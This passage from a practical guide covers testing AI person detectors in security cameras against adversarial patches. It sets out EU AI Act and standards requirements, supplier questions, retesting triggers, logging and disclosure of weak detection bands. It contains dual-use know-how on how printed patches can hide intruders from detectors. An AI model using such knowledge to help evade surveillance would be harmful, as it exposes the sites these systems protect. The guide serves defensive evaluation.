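The report should give the number of crossings as well as the percentage for each verdict. It should also include the controls, weather, light readings, software version and settings, and the pass marks with the date the owner set them. If the owner temporarily accepts a failed band, the report should state who accepted the risk, what protection is in place in the meantime (such as a night guard) and when it ends.

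### What the EU AI Act requires

None of the main laws and standards covered here requires a test with adversarial patches. The EU's AI Act comes closest in Article 15, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and how the supplier measured it. Measures against attacks must cover adversarial examples "where appropriate". Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no test, so a supplier could argue that it had complied without testing any patches.

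These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain EU product laws. High-risk systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

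Many cameras that only detect people will probably fall outside the high-risk class. The table draws on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May.

| What the camera system does | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Compares passers-by with a database of faces | High-risk, unless the Act prohibits the use altogether |
| Infers aggression from posture, gait or faces | High-risk, as emotion recognition |
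| Searches for a number plate, a red scarf or a suspicious object | Not high-risk as biometric identification |
| Detects any person in a closed yard, without identifying anyone | Probably not high-risk |
| Detects intruders at a power station or waterworks | Probably not high-risk under the draft, but uncertain |

The last row is uncertain because AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The Commission's draft guidelines exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which seems to rule out an intruder alarm. But in July, after the draft was published, the EU adopted a new definition of "safety component" that includes components whose failure endangers people or property. An operator should therefore check the final guidelines, which are due by the end of 2026 according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI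 Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explains that the guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Behaviour analysis, as at Kottbusser Tor, may or may not count as emotion recognition. Under the draft, software that only detects an obvious movement does not, but software that uses the movement to infer anger does. Police systems need a separate check because Annex III has its own entry for law enforcement.

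Even a high-risk system's paperwork may not show whether anyone tested it against adversarial patches. The July amendment confirms that a system can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Harmonised standards, which suppliers can follow to show that they comply, might eventually provide detailed test methods. But only one such standard existed by October 2026, and it covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

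### NIST and the test schemes for video analytics

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, is voluntary. An evaluator can use the terms in its 2025 edition to state what the attacker knew, but it contains no test procedure or pass mark for cameras.

The Home Office's i-LIDS scheme, now withdrawn, was closer to what the yard needs, but it predates the adversarial patch. IEC's 2026 standard for testing video analytics does not cover patches either.

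A supplier can therefore follow all of these documents and still not know how its product responds to a patch. An owner who wants a patch test has to require it in the contract.

### Questions for a supplier

The best time to ask for access and test results is before signing the contract, when the supplier still wants the sale. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists documented error rates and limits, along with reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. A buyer can ask for the same evidence even when the product is not classed as high-risk.

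| Ask the supplier for | What to look for in the answer |
|---|---|
| The detector, its version, input size and confidence threshold | Exact settings for this site, including any retraining |
| The missed-alarm rate without an attack | Number of crossings, distances, lighting and alarm rule |
| Results of patch tests | Plain-board controls, printed patches and the worst distance, as well as the average |
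| Results for any defence | Adaptive attacks, the number tried and the effect on people without patches |
| Access for an independent white-box test | A secure way to use the model under contract |
| A way to replay recordings and export scores | Boxes below the threshold, with times and track numbers |
| Notice of updates | Time to test a new version, and a way to return to the old one |
| The supplier's view of the product's class under the AI Act | A written reason based on the product's intended purpose |

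A supplier's claim that its detector is robust to adversarial attacks is useful only if the supplier says which attacks it tried and how recent they were.

A supplier that says its product is exempt from a high-risk category because the product's role is minor must document its reasons and register the product in an EU database. The Commission's draft encourages buyers to check that entry. It also notes that operators of critical infrastructure can demand compliance in a contract without revealing that the state has designated them as critical.

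The contract should also specify who may see the results. A buyer who finds a weakness needs to be free to tell the supplier, the insurer, the police and an outside evaluator.

### How much to publish

If owners keep every result secret, other sites with the same product stay exposed, and suppliers have less reason to improve it. Tests that found little effect are worth publishing too, because researchers sometimes leave them out, as Bagley and colleagues did.

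But a full report on the yard would tell a burglar to cross between 5 and 10 metres from the camera, and which kind of patch to bring. The owner can separate the method from the details of the site:

- The public version can include the test design, the controls, the type of detector and the results for several sites combined.
- The supplier needs the settings, the recordings and the patches that succeeded.
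- Only people who protect the yard need the camera positions, the weak band and the temporary measures.

The owner should tell the supplier about a serious weakness before publishing it, and the two should agree a publication date. If the supplier issues a software update, the evaluator should test it with newly computed patches before anyone announces that the problem is solved. Berlin's surveillance specification leaked, which is a reason to keep the confidential version of the report short and store the pattern files separately.

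### When to test again

A verdict applies to the system as it was during the trial. These events should lead to a new test:

| Event | Why the old result may not hold | Minimum new test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may miss different people and respond to different patches | Clean and patched crossings, with newly computed patches |
| Changed threshold or alarm rule | The same detections may produce different alarms | Replay of old logs, ordinary nights, then new crossings |
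| Moved camera, new lens or new image settings | The patch and the person look different to the detector | Photographic grid, then crossings in every affected band |
| New or changed defence | It may blank out people or slow the system | All six steps of the defence test |
| Newly published attack | The old test set may no longer include the strongest patch | Test on pictures from the site; print the patch if it beats the old ones |
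| New lighting, fence or trailer layout | People may be darker, partly hidden or on a new route | Clean crossings on the changed routes, then patched ones |
| Fewer patrols or more valuable cargo | A miss would do more harm | New pass marks, then a check of the old results against them |

Replaying old recordings is an easy first check on a new model. If the new version misses people the old one found, the owner can reject it without staging any new crossings. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the patches in the recordings were computed for other models.

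Suppliers may also update a product without telling the owner. The yard's software should record its version number every night and alert the owner when it changes. If the design of a high-risk system changes significantly after the Act's rules start to apply, the system loses the exemption for products already on the market. The supplier would then have to show compliance at about the time the owner needed a new test. A yearly test is sensible even if nothing seems to have changed, since lenses get dirty and trees grow.

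### What to log in operation

A log of alarms alone cannot reveal a successful hiding attack, so the yard's system should keep:

- the software version, settings and clock time, with a record of who changed what;
- the same boxes, scores and track numbers as in the walk-throughs;
- tracks that started but never triggered an alarm;
- cases in which one camera detected a person and an overlapping camera did not;
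- camera faults, skipped frames and the number of frames analysed per second;
- every alarm, with the operator's decision and how long it took.

Several low scores in a line across the strip could come from a person the detector nearly missed, or from a fox or a moving shadow, so someone has to look at the video. The owner should keep the recordings long enough for that, within the limits of data-protection law.

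The owner can also look for misses by running a second detector, from a different model family, on each night's recordings. This detector can be slower and more thorough because it does not have to keep up with live video. If it finds a person the live system did not report, that is a possible miss, although a patch could still fool both detectors.

A weekly test crossing also helps. A member of staff without a patch crosses the strip at a randomly chosen distance while a colleague checks that the alarm reaches the operator. If an update made the system miss half of all people, four weekly crossings would have a 94% chance of revealing it. A year of 52 crossings without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate for people without a patch was below 5.6%, averaged over the distances and weather of those crossings.
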